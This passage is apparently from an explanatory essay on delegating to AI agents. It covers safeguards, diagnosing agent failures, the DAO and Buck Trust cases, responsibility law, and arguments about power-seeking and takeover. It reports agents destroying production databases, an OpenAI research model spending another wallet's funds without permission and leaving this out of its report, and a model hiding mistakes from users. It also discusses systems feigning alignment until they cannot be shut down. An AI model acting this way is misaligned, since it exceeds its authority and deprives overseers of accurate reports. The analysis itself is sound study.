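Lobstar Wilde usually gave away a few hundred dollars at a time, so a cap of $500 per gift would hardly have affected its giving. But the payment system would have had to calculate each gift's value itself. If Pash's explanation is right, the agent treated its 52 million tokens as having cost about $300, so it would have allowed the transfer if it had applied the cap. ITC.ua quotes Pash advising developers not to give agents guardrails.

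For deletions, the equivalent of a spending cap is a token that works only on the test system. A spending cap itself doesn't prevent deletions, and a limit of one a day would not have helped, because one was enough to do the damage. The restricted token barely slows the agent, but someone has to find every other token the agent could use.

**Delays.** Railway already had a suitable delay when the agent deleted Crane's database. Anyone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to change their mind, but the delay didn't apply when a program sent the same command directly. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explains this to another customer, whose volume had disappeared on 13 April, eleven days before Crane's. Railway announced the same 48-hour delay for commands from programs in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

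Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so even an hour's delay would have saved his data. Forty-eight hours may still be too short for something that people rarely use, since a deletion on Friday afternoon becomes final on Sunday afternoon. Delaying deletions also doesn't protect against other ways of destroying data. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, a Railway user reports that an agent mistakenly connected a new program to the live database and overwrote the data.

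A delay would have defeated the purpose of Knight's fast trading program. An extra minute also wouldn't have helped much, because people needed 45 minutes to stop the trading.

**Approval.** SMARS made almost 1,500 trades a second, so nobody could have approved them one at a time. If asked, Crane would presumably have refused to let the agent delete his live database, and Pash might well have questioned a gift of 52 million tokens. But the request has to reach a person, because an agent can type "delete" itself if that is all the system requires. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner.

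Approval also takes time. Before the mistaken gift, Lobstar Wilde had been stuck for more than six hours while Pash slept, and a request sent that night would have waited just as long. Approval may not prevent a mistake either, since Grigorev saw what the agent intended and let it continue. He would probably have agreed to a request that read "Run terraform destroy?", but one that named the course database and its nearly two million rows of answers might have stopped him.

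Watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong is even less dependable, because there may be too little time to react. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a developer who said that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his files in 103 seconds. The story is based on a Reddit post that he has since removed, but the PocketOS incident was even faster, at nine seconds.

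**Backups.** A backup protects data only if the agent can't delete it along with the original. Crane and Grigorev both lost their backups this way, and each man got his data back because the hosting company could still recover it. Even a backup the agent can't delete lacks any data added since it was made. Grigorev's system made its latest nightly copy at 2 a.m., about 21 hours before the deletion. He now keeps separate backups and has a program restore one every night to check that it works. This barely slows his other work, but he pays to store the extra copies.

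Backups can't recover money. No copy of Knight's records would have cancelled its trades, and Infobae describes the Lobstar Wilde transfer as irreversible.

Grigorev also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He reads each plan and runs the commands himself, which is practical for a website whose servers rarely change. Knight could not have a person check each action, because its customers were paying for speed. It needed a limit that stopped the program without waiting for anyone to understand what had gone wrong.

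## Judging afterwards who intended the outcome

Stopping a faulty agent limits the loss, but the owner still has to work out what to fix, and anyone who lost money will want to know who should pay. To answer either question, the owner has to distinguish between what she said, what she meant, what the agent was trying to do and what happened.

### Said, meant, aimed at, happened

Suppose a shop owner tells her buying agent to keep the shelves full, and a month later they are full of candles that nobody wants.

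| What differs | How the candles got there | Where the fault probably lies |
|---|---|---|
| What she said and what she meant | She meant goods that sell, but candles were the cheapest way to fill a shelf | The objective |
| What she said and what the agent aimed at | The agent wanted to send business to a candle supplier | The agent's aims |
| What the agent aimed at and what happened | It tried to order 12 candles and ordered 12 cases | Execution |
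| What she meant then and what she would want now | She did want candles, but then a candle shop opened next door | Possibly nowhere |

A mismatch between the instructions and the agent's action can also help the owner. If she types 1,000 when she means 100, a sensible agent will query the figure or order 100. Ordering 100 would look like disobedience to someone who compared the order only with her text. But judging only by results would excuse an agent that ignored her for its own reasons and got lucky.

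The sociologist Robert Merton analysed why plans go wrong in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). People may act in ignorance because they couldn't have known what would follow or lacked the resources to find out. They may also make errors, often by assuming that what worked before will work again, as with Waddell & Reed's use of trading volume. Some ignore other consequences because they want the immediate result so much, as Midas did, or because they act from a sense of duty. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. If a shop announces that Saturday will be crowded, customers may stay away.

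These causes mostly explain why a principal's words or plans fall short, but they don't cover an agent that is working towards something else. Merton also warned that people revise their purposes afterwards, like the rider who falls off his horse and claims he was simply dismounting. An owner's memory of what she meant is therefore weak evidence, as is the PocketOS agent's explanation of the deletion. A note of her purpose written before the agent started is much better evidence.

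### Finding the cause

The owner can narrow down the cause by rerunning the task in a copy of her systems that can't send orders to suppliers. She should first repeat it exactly, with the same model, instructions and starting data. If the agent over-orders candles in 18 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 68% to 99%, so the over-ordering is not a fluke.

Next she should change only the wording. Suppose she asks for shelves full of goods that will sell within a month, and the agent now over-orders in only one run of 20. The original wording is then the likely cause. If the wording made no difference, chance would produce an improvement at least that large about once in 34 million attempts. A drop from 18 runs to 14 would be weak evidence, since chance would produce a drop at least that large about 12% of the time.

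The new wording should explain what she wants, not just forbid the mistake. "Never order more than 100 candles" might stop the over-ordering whatever its cause, but an agent that favoured the candle supplier could obey it and start buying the same supplier's soap.

If the mistakes differ from run to run, with too many candles in one and no soap in the next, poor execution is the first explanation to consider. But vague instructions can also cause this, because the agent has to guess what the owner wants and may guess differently each time. Rewording the instructions is therefore a useful test in this case too. If all the runs then produce sensible orders, the agent was competent but lacked information.

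Finally, she can give the original instruction to a different agent, ideally a model from another company or a person who knows shops. If the second agent also buys candles, the wording is probably at fault. If only the first does, the cause is more likely its abilities or its aims. To tell which, she can ask the first agent, in a fresh run, what a shop owner would want. If it answers correctly, it doesn't lack the knowledge, though it may have failed to use it when it filled the shop with candles.

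This procedure can't establish what the owner meant, so she has to supply that herself. Like any test, it may miss an agent with hidden aims. Some cases can't be rerun. Nobody can recreate the market of 6 May 2010, and a supplier may have withdrawn the model that made the mistake. A repair that works also doesn't always show who was at fault, because causes can combine. If loose wording gave a disloyal agent its opportunity, tighter wording would remove the mistake without making the agent loyal.

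### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared record of transactions that thousands of computers maintain. In the spring of 2016, investors put in about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. They were to vote on what to finance, and those who disagreed could leave with their share.

In June, someone withdrew far more than their share of the fund. An account in Fortune (2026) compares the flaw that allowed this to a cash machine that hands out money before it updates the balance. The account's writer was one of the people who had started writing a call for a moratorium on the fund that May.

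Suppose an investor has 100 ether in the fund. The fund's program checks the balance, sends 100 ether and only then sets the balance to zero. But the recipient can also be a program that requests another withdrawal as soon as the ether arrives. The recorded balance is still 100, so the fund pays again. Thirty withdrawals yield 3,000 ether. About $60 million left the fund this way.

This case is easy to diagnose. Every computer that ran the code got the same result, and updating the balance before sending the money would have removed the flaw. The program had no aims of its own, and the attacker, who did, was not acting for the other investors. The fault was therefore in the code, which did not match what its backers meant. In Merton's terms the cause was closer to error than to ignorance, since other developers had publicised this kind of bug days earlier. Slock.it, the company behind the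 code, had replied that no DAO funds were at risk.

It is less clear what the investors had agreed to. Under the fund's terms, the code overrode any description of it in ordinary language. Someone claiming to be the attacker argued in an open letter that the withdrawals were therefore legitimate, though nobody has confirmed who wrote it. The argument has some force, because people who choose to be bound by code give up the usual protection against a badly drafted term. But hardly any of the investors could have checked the code, and none would have invested knowing that one member could take everyone's money.

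Ethereum's users settled the matter themselves in July 2016, when most of them adopted a software change that let investors recover their ether. The change put what the investors meant ahead of what the code allowed. A minority rejected it and continued the old record under the name Ethereum Classic, in which the withdrawals still stand.

### The Buck Trust

Beryl Buck, a widow in Marin County, north of San Francisco, died in 1975, so unlike The DAO's investors, she could not say what she had meant. *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) quotes her will, which left most of her estate for "providing care for the needy in Marin County" and for other charitable purposes there.

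Her main asset was stock in Belridge Oil, a small company with large reserves. *The San Francisco Foundation* (Augsburger, Chang and Meehan, 1998) values the bequest at $7.6 million when she died, while the tax authorities allowed a deduction of about $11.7 million for the shares. In 1979 Shell bought the shares for $3,665 each, or $253 million in total.

Marin was the second-wealthiest county in the United States. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, served five counties. Its own account, *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, describes giving tens of millions of dollars a year to the richest county in the Bay Area, far more than it gave to all the others combined. The foundation's rules allowed it to change the purpose of a gift only by a unanimous vote. In January 1984, four members of the committee voted to change the restriction, two voted against and one abstained.

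The Foundation then asked a court to apply *cy pres*, a doctrine that lets judges redirect a charitable gift if its purpose has become impossible, impracticable or illegal. It argued that spending so much in Marin was impracticable and inefficient, but did not claim that Marin had run out of needs. Its director had written a year earlier that worthwhile requests would exceed the trust's income for at least five more years.

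According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), Buck thought she was leaving stock worth $10 million. Nobody disputed what she had said, only whether she had meant it for a sum more than twenty times as large. John Simon, a professor at Yale, argued that foundations usually keep some proportion between the size of a fund and the area it serves. He thought Buck's gift had ended up so far from that standard that one had to ask whether she would have wanted to be the only exception.

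The other side had some good evidence. Buck made five wills between 1961 and 1973, and all of them restricted the money to Marin. They show a settled wish, but she made them all before the stock's price rose, so they are like repeated runs under the same conditions. Her lawyer, John Elliott Cook, gave more useful evidence. He said that she and her husband had thought the stock was worth much more than its market price and had told him to hold it, so she apparently expected a large increase, if not one this large. But Cook was also a trustee who opposed the petition, so he wasn't a neutral witness.

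After nearly six months of trial, the Foundation dropped its petition and resigned. Other parties persisted, so the court still had to rule. On 15 August 1986 it refused to change the trust and found that Buck had wanted the money to stay in Marin "irrespective of its value". Dale explains that the legal test had made this result likely, because showing that money would do more good elsewhere does not show that a gift is impracticable. The lawyers received over $12 million from the trust, about the value the tax authorities had allowed for the shares. According to its *Our History*, the new Marin Community Foundation took over the trust in January 1987.

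The Foundation's work covered five counties, so its reading of Buck's wishes suited its own mission. It had also accepted the trust already knowing of the higher value. That doesn't make the reading wrong, but an agent can easily attribute its own opinions to a principal who can no longer answer.

Dale suggests that the will might have prevented the dispute with one more sentence saying that the restriction applied regardless of the estate's value. A principal who wants an instruction to stop applying above a certain sum can name that sum.

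### OpenAI's test-funds case

In June 2026, a research model at OpenAI spent funds without permission. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that the training task was to update a prototype for cryptocurrency trading and install programs on a test network, which charges fees in a test currency with no market value. When the model couldn't obtain any, it paid the fee from an account that wasn't its own. Its final report described the task as complete and omitted where the currency came from.

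OpenAI discovered the incident 91 days later, while reviewing earlier activity, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent*.

It's unclear how explicit the instructions were. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* quotes OpenAI as saying it "gave no permission" to spend funds from accounts the model found. That could mean the instructions banned such spending, or that they didn't mention it, in which case the objective had a gap.

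But the model considered whether using the funds was ethical and concluded that they were worthless and effectively abandoned, according to its recorded reasoning quoted in Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*. OpenAI's interpretation is that a model may decide for itself that spending the funds would hurt nobody, and then act as if the owner had agreed. Incompetence doesn't explain this, since the model did what it set out to do. Poorly worded instructions explain at most part of it, because an agent that doubts its authority can stop and ask.

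The omission from the final report is harder to interpret. Engadget writes that the agent hid what it had done, and Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* presents the omission as a decision to keep quiet. But the reasoning they quote is about spending the funds, not what to report. A model that had just judged the funds worthless might have left them out as a minor detail.

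Deliberate concealment is also plausible. The Paypers describes an earlier disclosure in which a GPT-5.6 Sol model, from the same family, put instructions into its task summaries to hide mistakes from users. OpenAI cautioned that its disclosures weren't meant to show how often such things happen. A rerun that asked for a list of every account used would help separate concealment from carelessness. A careless model would probably list the account, so a second omission would be much more suspicious.

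### Can an AI system intend an outcome?

Saying that the model hid the spending implies that it intended to, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine can intend anything. Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it does. On this view, it makes sense to say that a chess program wants to protect its queen. John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a program only manipulates symbols, without understanding what they mean. Any purpose we find in it would then belong to the people who built or used it.

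*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, defines intention in a way that avoids the question of understanding. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is one of its reasons for acting. To test this, we suppose the outcome was going to happen anyway and ask whether the agent would still have had reason to choose the same action over the alternatives.

If OpenAI had already paid the fee, the model would presumably not have looked for anyone else's account, so it intended to get the fee paid and used the account as a means. If the account had been going to lose the same amount anyway, the model would still have needed to pay its fee and would have acted in the same way, so the owner's loss was a side effect.

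This sense of "intend" is enough for an owner who wants to predict what the agent will do next, but probably not for blaming the agent. When we blame people, we assume they could understand why the act was wrong and could have acted on that reason. A recorded line about ethics is some evidence that an agent has this capacity, but a model trained on human writing would produce similar sentences with or without it.

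### The responsibility gap

If the machine can't properly be blamed, perhaps nobody can. Andreas Matthias made this argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We hold people responsible for a machine only if they had control over it, and control requires knowing how it will behave and being able to change that. A machine that learns while it operates can acquire rules its manufacturer never wrote and its operator can't inspect. If it then does harm, neither had enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought impractical, or accept that it can't assign responsibility for some of what they do.

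Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that technology doesn't make a responsibility gap inevitable. People decide how to build and use machines, and they can also decide who will answer for them. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argued that we can hold someone responsible in several ways. We may ask a person to explain, apologise or make repairs without claiming that they controlled every step.

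The dispute is about how much a person must foresee to be responsible. Nik Pash could not have predicted Lobstar Wilde's gift to a stranger, but he could have predicted that an agent with an unlimited wallet might some day send too much. If responsibility requires foreseeing the particular act, almost every learning system can do things for which no one is responsible. If foreseeing the general kind of mistake is enough, someone is responsible in most of those cases, and the person who set the agent's limits usually has to answer for those limits.

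Part of the responsibility gap remains, because a company may test its agent properly, set sensible limits and still suffer a failure nobody had imagined. Blaming the company would be unfair, but a customer who lost money would still want it back. Courts can order compensation without finding moral fault, so the law has less need to fill this gap than Matthias's argument suggests.

### Who answers in law

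The law has largely avoided the question of machine intent by treating software as a tool of whoever uses it. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, states that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent in the legal sense. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, but it requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person it would bind.

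Treating an AI agent as a tool can be stricter on its owner than the law on employees is on an employer. When an employee exceeds his authority, his employer can sometimes escape the contract by showing that the other side had no reason to think the employee had permission. If an AI agent is only a tool, it has no separate authority to exceed, so its purchase looks like the owner's own act.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal hears small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but the airline's argument hasn't looked promising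 in any later case.

The leading case on mistaken trades between programs is *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. A fault on Quoine's trading platform left few offers in the market, and B2C2's program sold ether at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and the court ruled that doing so broke its contract with B2C2.

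Quoine had argued that the trades were void because of an obvious mistake. Since the programs followed fixed rules, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known or believed, and found that he had not set out to exploit anyone's error. One judge dissented, reasoning that any honest trader who saw those prices would have realised at once that something was wrong.

That approach is difficult to apply to an agent built on a language model, because nobody programs its individual offers. In 2024 the UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a model law that offers an alternative, though it has no force in a country until that country enacts it. The model law attributes a system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out. An optional article makes an exception if that person could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew or should have known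 this. The exception would probably protect a shop whose agent sold a $5,000 ring for $5, but not one whose agent bought too many candles at the normal price.

For harm outside contracts, a California law in force since January 2026 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, so the dispute that Matthias started remains open. The European Union's revised product liability directive counts software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim compensation for injury and for damage to property or data, so it doesn't help a business whose agent made a bad purchase.

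Criminal liability is harder to establish, because it usually requires a guilty state of mind. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that focuses on the risks of AI, notes that breaking into a computer system is illegal under existing law only if a human defendant intentionally or knowingly gained access without authorisation. If an agent breaks in without being asked to, there may be no such person. The agent's owner might still have to pay for the damage, and prosecutors might have a case if she knew what the agent was likely to do and let it continue.

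## Deciding when there will be no second attempt

A court can order compensation only if somebody is left to pay it. Small trials, reruns and rewritten objectives likewise work only if the principal survives the mistake and still controls something afterwards. A principal who hands over a national economy, or everything a civilisation could ever reach, can't rely on that.

A mistake becomes permanent if it destroys something nobody can replace, or if the agent can stop people from correcting it. Size alone doesn't make it permanent. Countries have rebuilt their economies after wars and hyperinflation, often with outside help. A civilisation that handed over everything would have nobody outside it to help it rebuild.

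### What a delay is worth

Suppose a country's economy will produce 1 unit a year for the next 100 years. Handing it to an agent has a 90% chance of doubling its output and a 10% chance of ruining it immediately and permanently. Handing it over now yields an average of 0.9 × 200 = 180 units, compared with 100 from never doing so.

If the country waits a year, it produces 1 unit in that year and has 99 years left. Waiting is the better choice if a year of research cuts the risk from 10% to below about 9.6%. Over 1,000 years, a cut of 0.04 percentage points is enough. The calculation leaves out rivals, who may hand over their own economies first. It also compares only averages, and many people would refuse a 10% chance of losing everything whatever the gain.

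Nobody can measure the risk of permanent ruin by repeatedly handing over control, so estimates have to rest on arguments about what the agent, or an economy of agents, would do.

### A consistent agent with the wrong goal

The best-known argument comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). John Danaher's summary for IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technology, sets out its premises:

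- The first superintelligent system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
- High intelligence doesn't guarantee benevolence, so the system might have almost any goal.
- Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. This is called *instrumental convergence*.
- People consist of matter that the system could use, and they depend on more of it to live.

If all four are true, the system could threaten human survival without any hostility towards people.

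The argument is about errors in the goal, not in the machinery. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, compares two ways a satnav can fail. A satnav given the wrong address competently guides the driver to the wrong place, but one with crossed wires probably doesn't work at all. The kind of catastrophe Bostrom describes therefore requires developers to get nearly everything right except the goal.

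It could happen through perverse instantiation, as in the story of the Outcome Pump. Told to make people smile, a system might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles. Bostrom adds that a system that knows its programmers didn't mean this might pretend to share their intentions until they could no longer switch it off.

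Another is *infrastructure profusion*, where the agent turns more and more of the world into equipment for a goal that looked harmless. An agent asked to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, might convert the solar system into computers.

Modest goals may not prevent this. Suppose an agent wants only ten paperclips, has made them, and is 99.9999% sure of the count. It can still become more certain by recounting them or building better instruments. If nothing else matters to it, even a tiny increase in certainty is worth any amount of material. Bostrom argues that telling it to stop at 95% certainty isn't safe either, because nothing guarantees that it will reach 95% by ordinary means.

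The paperclip example assumes that the agent loses nothing by using resources. Suppose instead that success is worth 1 and each dollar spent subtracts a millionth. The agent's remaining doubt about success is one in a million, so it will spend at most $1 to remove it. But the dollar cost is itself a proxy, and the agent still has no reason to leave alone anything it can take without paying.

### Taking from regions the agent does not care about

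Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the premise about resources into a mathematical model. Their universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among them and chooses an action in each, which may use up resources or produce more. Its utility depends only on the final state of each region:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

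The agent is *indifferent* to region i if Uᵢ is the same in every state. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for a region that returns all the resources the agent puts in, plus some extra. Solar panels are an example, because they eventually collect more energy than it took to make them.

Let u be the most utility the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from region i. Suppose a cheap lunch in region i would provide enough resources for a plan elsewhere worth more than u. If the agent is indifferent to region i, every optimal strategy takes resources from it, because any strategy that doesn't can get at most u from the other regions.

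An agent that cares about region i may still take resources from it. If the region's best and worst states differ in value by Δ, the agent takes resources from it whenever the plan elsewhere is worth more than u + Δ. Region i is much like an attribute missing from a proxy, except that the agent may give it some weight.

Their toy example represents each region as a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. Changing a 0 into a 1 uses one unit of energy. The agent wants as many 1s as possible but values them more in some regions than in others.

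Suppose people live in a region that reads 1011, which is exactly what they want. Another region reads 0000, and the agent values each 1 there at 2.

| Value of a 1 in the people's region | People's region at the end | Other region at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | XXXX | 1111 |
| 0.5 | XXXX | 1111 |
| 3 | 1111 | 1XX0 or 1XXX |

At a value of 0.5, the agent cares about the people's region, but burning a 1 there loses only 0.5 and provides the energy for a gain of 2 elsewhere. At a value of 3, it burns bits in the other region and uses the energy to improve the people's region by its own standard, but the people still don't get the pattern they wanted.

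In this model, the agent leaves a region alone only if taking its resources would use up more than they are worth. The fact that space holds far more energy is therefore not enough to make a powerful system leave the Earth alone, although some critics have argued that it would be. The Earth's resources include sunlight, and a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of it a day, or about 2.8 kilowatt-hours. The agent would trade with people, as others expect, but only for as long as trade yields more than force.

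The agent in the model always finds the best strategy and is not part of the world it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they can't say when a more limited agent would start to behave this way. They conclude that developers should either avoid building powerful maximisers or give them goals that capture what people value.

### Does useful power lead to catastrophe?

Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that these results fall well short of Bostrom's conclusion. Power may be useful for many goals, but it doesn't follow that many agents will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad writes that he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

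The OpenAI model that spent someone else's test currency did so because its task required currency. This is some evidence that agents will take resources they need for a task, but very weak evidence that an agent would disempower anyone to finish one.

Thorstad also points out that the weight on the people's region is a number in the model that designers could make large. He argues that we already knew an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly, much as he grinds coffee beans every morning without considering their welfare.

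He also suggests some simple safeguards. The agent could estimate the probability γ that people would judge an act non-catastrophic, and multiply the act's value by γ. A drastic plan worth 1,000 with a γ of 1% would count as 10, while an ordinary plan worth 50 with a γ of 99% would count as 49.5. But with the same γ, a drastic plan worth 10,000 would count as 100, and the agent would choose it instead. He offers an alternative that avoids this problem, in which the agent ignores every act whose γ is below some threshold. Both versions rely on the agent's estimate of γ, however, and an agent that searches widely may find plans for which the estimate is badly wrong.

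Another theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), relies on counting. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down or settle permanently in one of three other states, and we assign rewards to the four states at random. Shutdown has the highest reward only a quarter of the time, so the agent usually avoids it.

Thorstad responds by replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states, the highest reward is there 100 times out of 103, so most agents should enter it voluntarily. A defender of the original argument could reply that a sensible agent would see all the dreams as nearly the same, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent wants, and the argument about shutdown fails too.

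Defenders of the wider argument still have some good replies. Developers can't type in a weight for human welfare, because they train a modern system and find out afterwards what it learned. Even if they could, they would have to define welfare correctly, or the system might turn 1011 into 1111. Thorstad notes that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, but Bostrom's argument allows for that, since a system can understand what people want without being motivated by it. Thorstad answers that someone has to argue for this lack of motivation rather than assume it. That seems fair, and the theorems don't supply the argument.

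Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes from a more abstract analysis that the claim that power is a convergent goal has at least some truth but might be of limited use for prediction, partly because it's often unclear which option offers more power. An agent choosing between money and allies might choose either, depending on its goal. This is less of a problem in the largest handovers, because control of everything includes both.

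A principal with no second attempt can also have good reason to delay without believing that catastrophe is likely. In the national economy example, a difference of less than half a percentage point was enough to justify a year's delay. But the theorems don't establish whether the risk is 10% or 0.01%.

### An agent with inconsistent preferences

Bostrom's argument assumes an agent that pursues one goal consistently. A second argument tries to show that advanced agents would become consistent even if they didn't start that way. It assumes that an advanced agent won't keep choosing options it considers worse, and that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will keep choosing them. An agent maximises expected utility when it gives every outcome a number and picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average, weighted by probability.

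The usual illustration is the money pump, as in the example of tea, coffee and cocoa. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A pays $1 each time to swap A for C, C for B and B for A. It ends up with its original item and $3 less. A trading program that completed 1,000 of these rounds a second would take $1 billion from the agent in just under four days.

Such an agent can waste a large stock of resources even if no one exploits the agent. Suppose it manages a valley and prefers forest to farmland, farmland to a reservoir, and a reservoir to forest. It floods the forest, drains the reservoir for farmland, and plants trees on the farms. Each conversion uses labour and fuel, and after a few rounds the soil may be too poor for trees or crops.

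An obedient agent can do the same if its instructions change back and forth. Britain nationalised most of its steel industry in 1951, began selling it back in 1953, nationalised it again in 1967 and privatised it in 1988. Each government could have had consistent preferences. An agent that could carry out every new instruction within a week would leave much less time to reconsider.

The agent may also notice the waste and change its preferences, or its developers may change them. Reversing any one of the three preferences would remove the cycle and stop the losses, but the principal would have a new problem because the result depends on which preference changes.

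| Preference that the agent reverses | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C |
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |

Any of the three items could become the agent's favourite. A principal who tested the agent before the change wouldn't know what it would want afterwards, and might already have handed over the stock.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Many writers on AI risk have cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can end up worse off by its own standards. Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no such theorems exist. The most famous candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four conditions, but it doesn't prove that an agent that violates those conditions can end up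 worse off.

One of the four conditions is *completeness*. For any two options, the agent must prefer one or be exactly indifferent. Thornley's counterexample is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither, even when a dollar is added to the egg. They aren't indifferent, because then they would prefer the egg with the dollar. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and an agent with such gaps can't be an expected-utility maximiser.

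A trader could try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. The agent can prevent this by following the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Since it has given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. The rule doesn't make it act against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg to the album.

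In this defence, Thornley assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming, can plan ahead, and has no circular preferences. In the money pump with A, B and C, the rule would stop the agent after one trade, but only by making it refuse B, which it prefers to the C it holds. The argument therefore shows that an agent can avoid waste without being a maximiser, but not that an agent with circular preferences can do so without going against one of them.

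Critics reply that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem is too narrow, because some results do link particular losses to particular kinds of inconsistency. Thornley agrees that this is true of inconsistent beliefs. For example, someone who thinks rain and no rain each have a 60% chance will pay 60 cents for a $1 bet on each, spending $1.20 to win $1. But that result doesn't constrain what an agent wants.

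In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah disputes a later step of the argument. Even if every advanced agent maximised some utility function, we could conclude very little about its behaviour, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to anything else, and it would have no use for power or resources.

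The same reasoning can justify the choices of an agent that seems to be money-pumped. Grace (2021) explains in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that an airline hasn't cheated a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, because she wanted the trip. An agent that goes from A back to A might similarly have wanted the journey.

One response is to rule out such preferences. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers agents that value only the state of the world at some final time. Such an agent has no reason to spend resources on a trip that ends where it began. Whether real agents are like this depends largely on their training. Developers who reward results, such as code that passes its tests, discourage an agent from taking actions that only bring it back to where it started. Shah's logic is correct, but it doesn't rule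 out training that produces agents that care about outcomes.

Grace argues instead that coherence can make some behaviour more likely even if it doesn't rule any out. In her example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by giving up the mornings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. An outside observer could explain these choices by inventing a preference for exactly this sequence. But if the assistant really wants the user to have money and a good membership, it has a reason to change how it chooses. Its developers also have a reason to fix it, and competitors that waste less may replace it.

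Grace expects these pressures to make agents more goal-directed, because an agent that wastes less pushes harder towards whatever it wants. But she doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressures are. People are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. An AI system might change faster, since developers can retrain it in weeks. The Hot Mess measurements don't settle the question, because they concern errors that vary between runs, not preferences.

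### Many agents with local objectives

Resources can also end up serving a purpose that nobody chose, even if every agent is consistent and obeys its own principal. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that this can happen because it's easier to train a system to raise a number than to serve the purpose behind it. For instance, a police force can use AI to reduce reported crime. At first this mostly means preventing crime, but eventually discouraging complaints and hiding failures may work better. In his scenario, companies pursue profit and politicians pursue approval in the same way, and people gradually lose the ability to tell whether their lives are improving.

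Christiano also describes a more sudden failure, in which some systems learn to seek influence for its own sake. This is closer to Bostrom's argument than the slower failure, which can happen without any system seeking power.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, explains why people might be unable to correct the drift. Its main premise is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over most of this work, institutions have less reason to look after people. The effects reinforce one another, because those who gain wealth from AI can use that wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

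Loyal agents can produce a result that none of their principals wants. Suppose 100 companies each have an AI agent that protects the company's profits. Each agent can take a step that earns its company $1 million but costs all 100 companies $30,000 each, or $3 million in total. Whatever the others do, a company gains $970,000 if its agent takes the step. But if all 100 agents take it, each company earns $1 million and loses $3 million. Better instructions to any single agent wouldn't help, since a company that held back alone would be $970,000 worse off.

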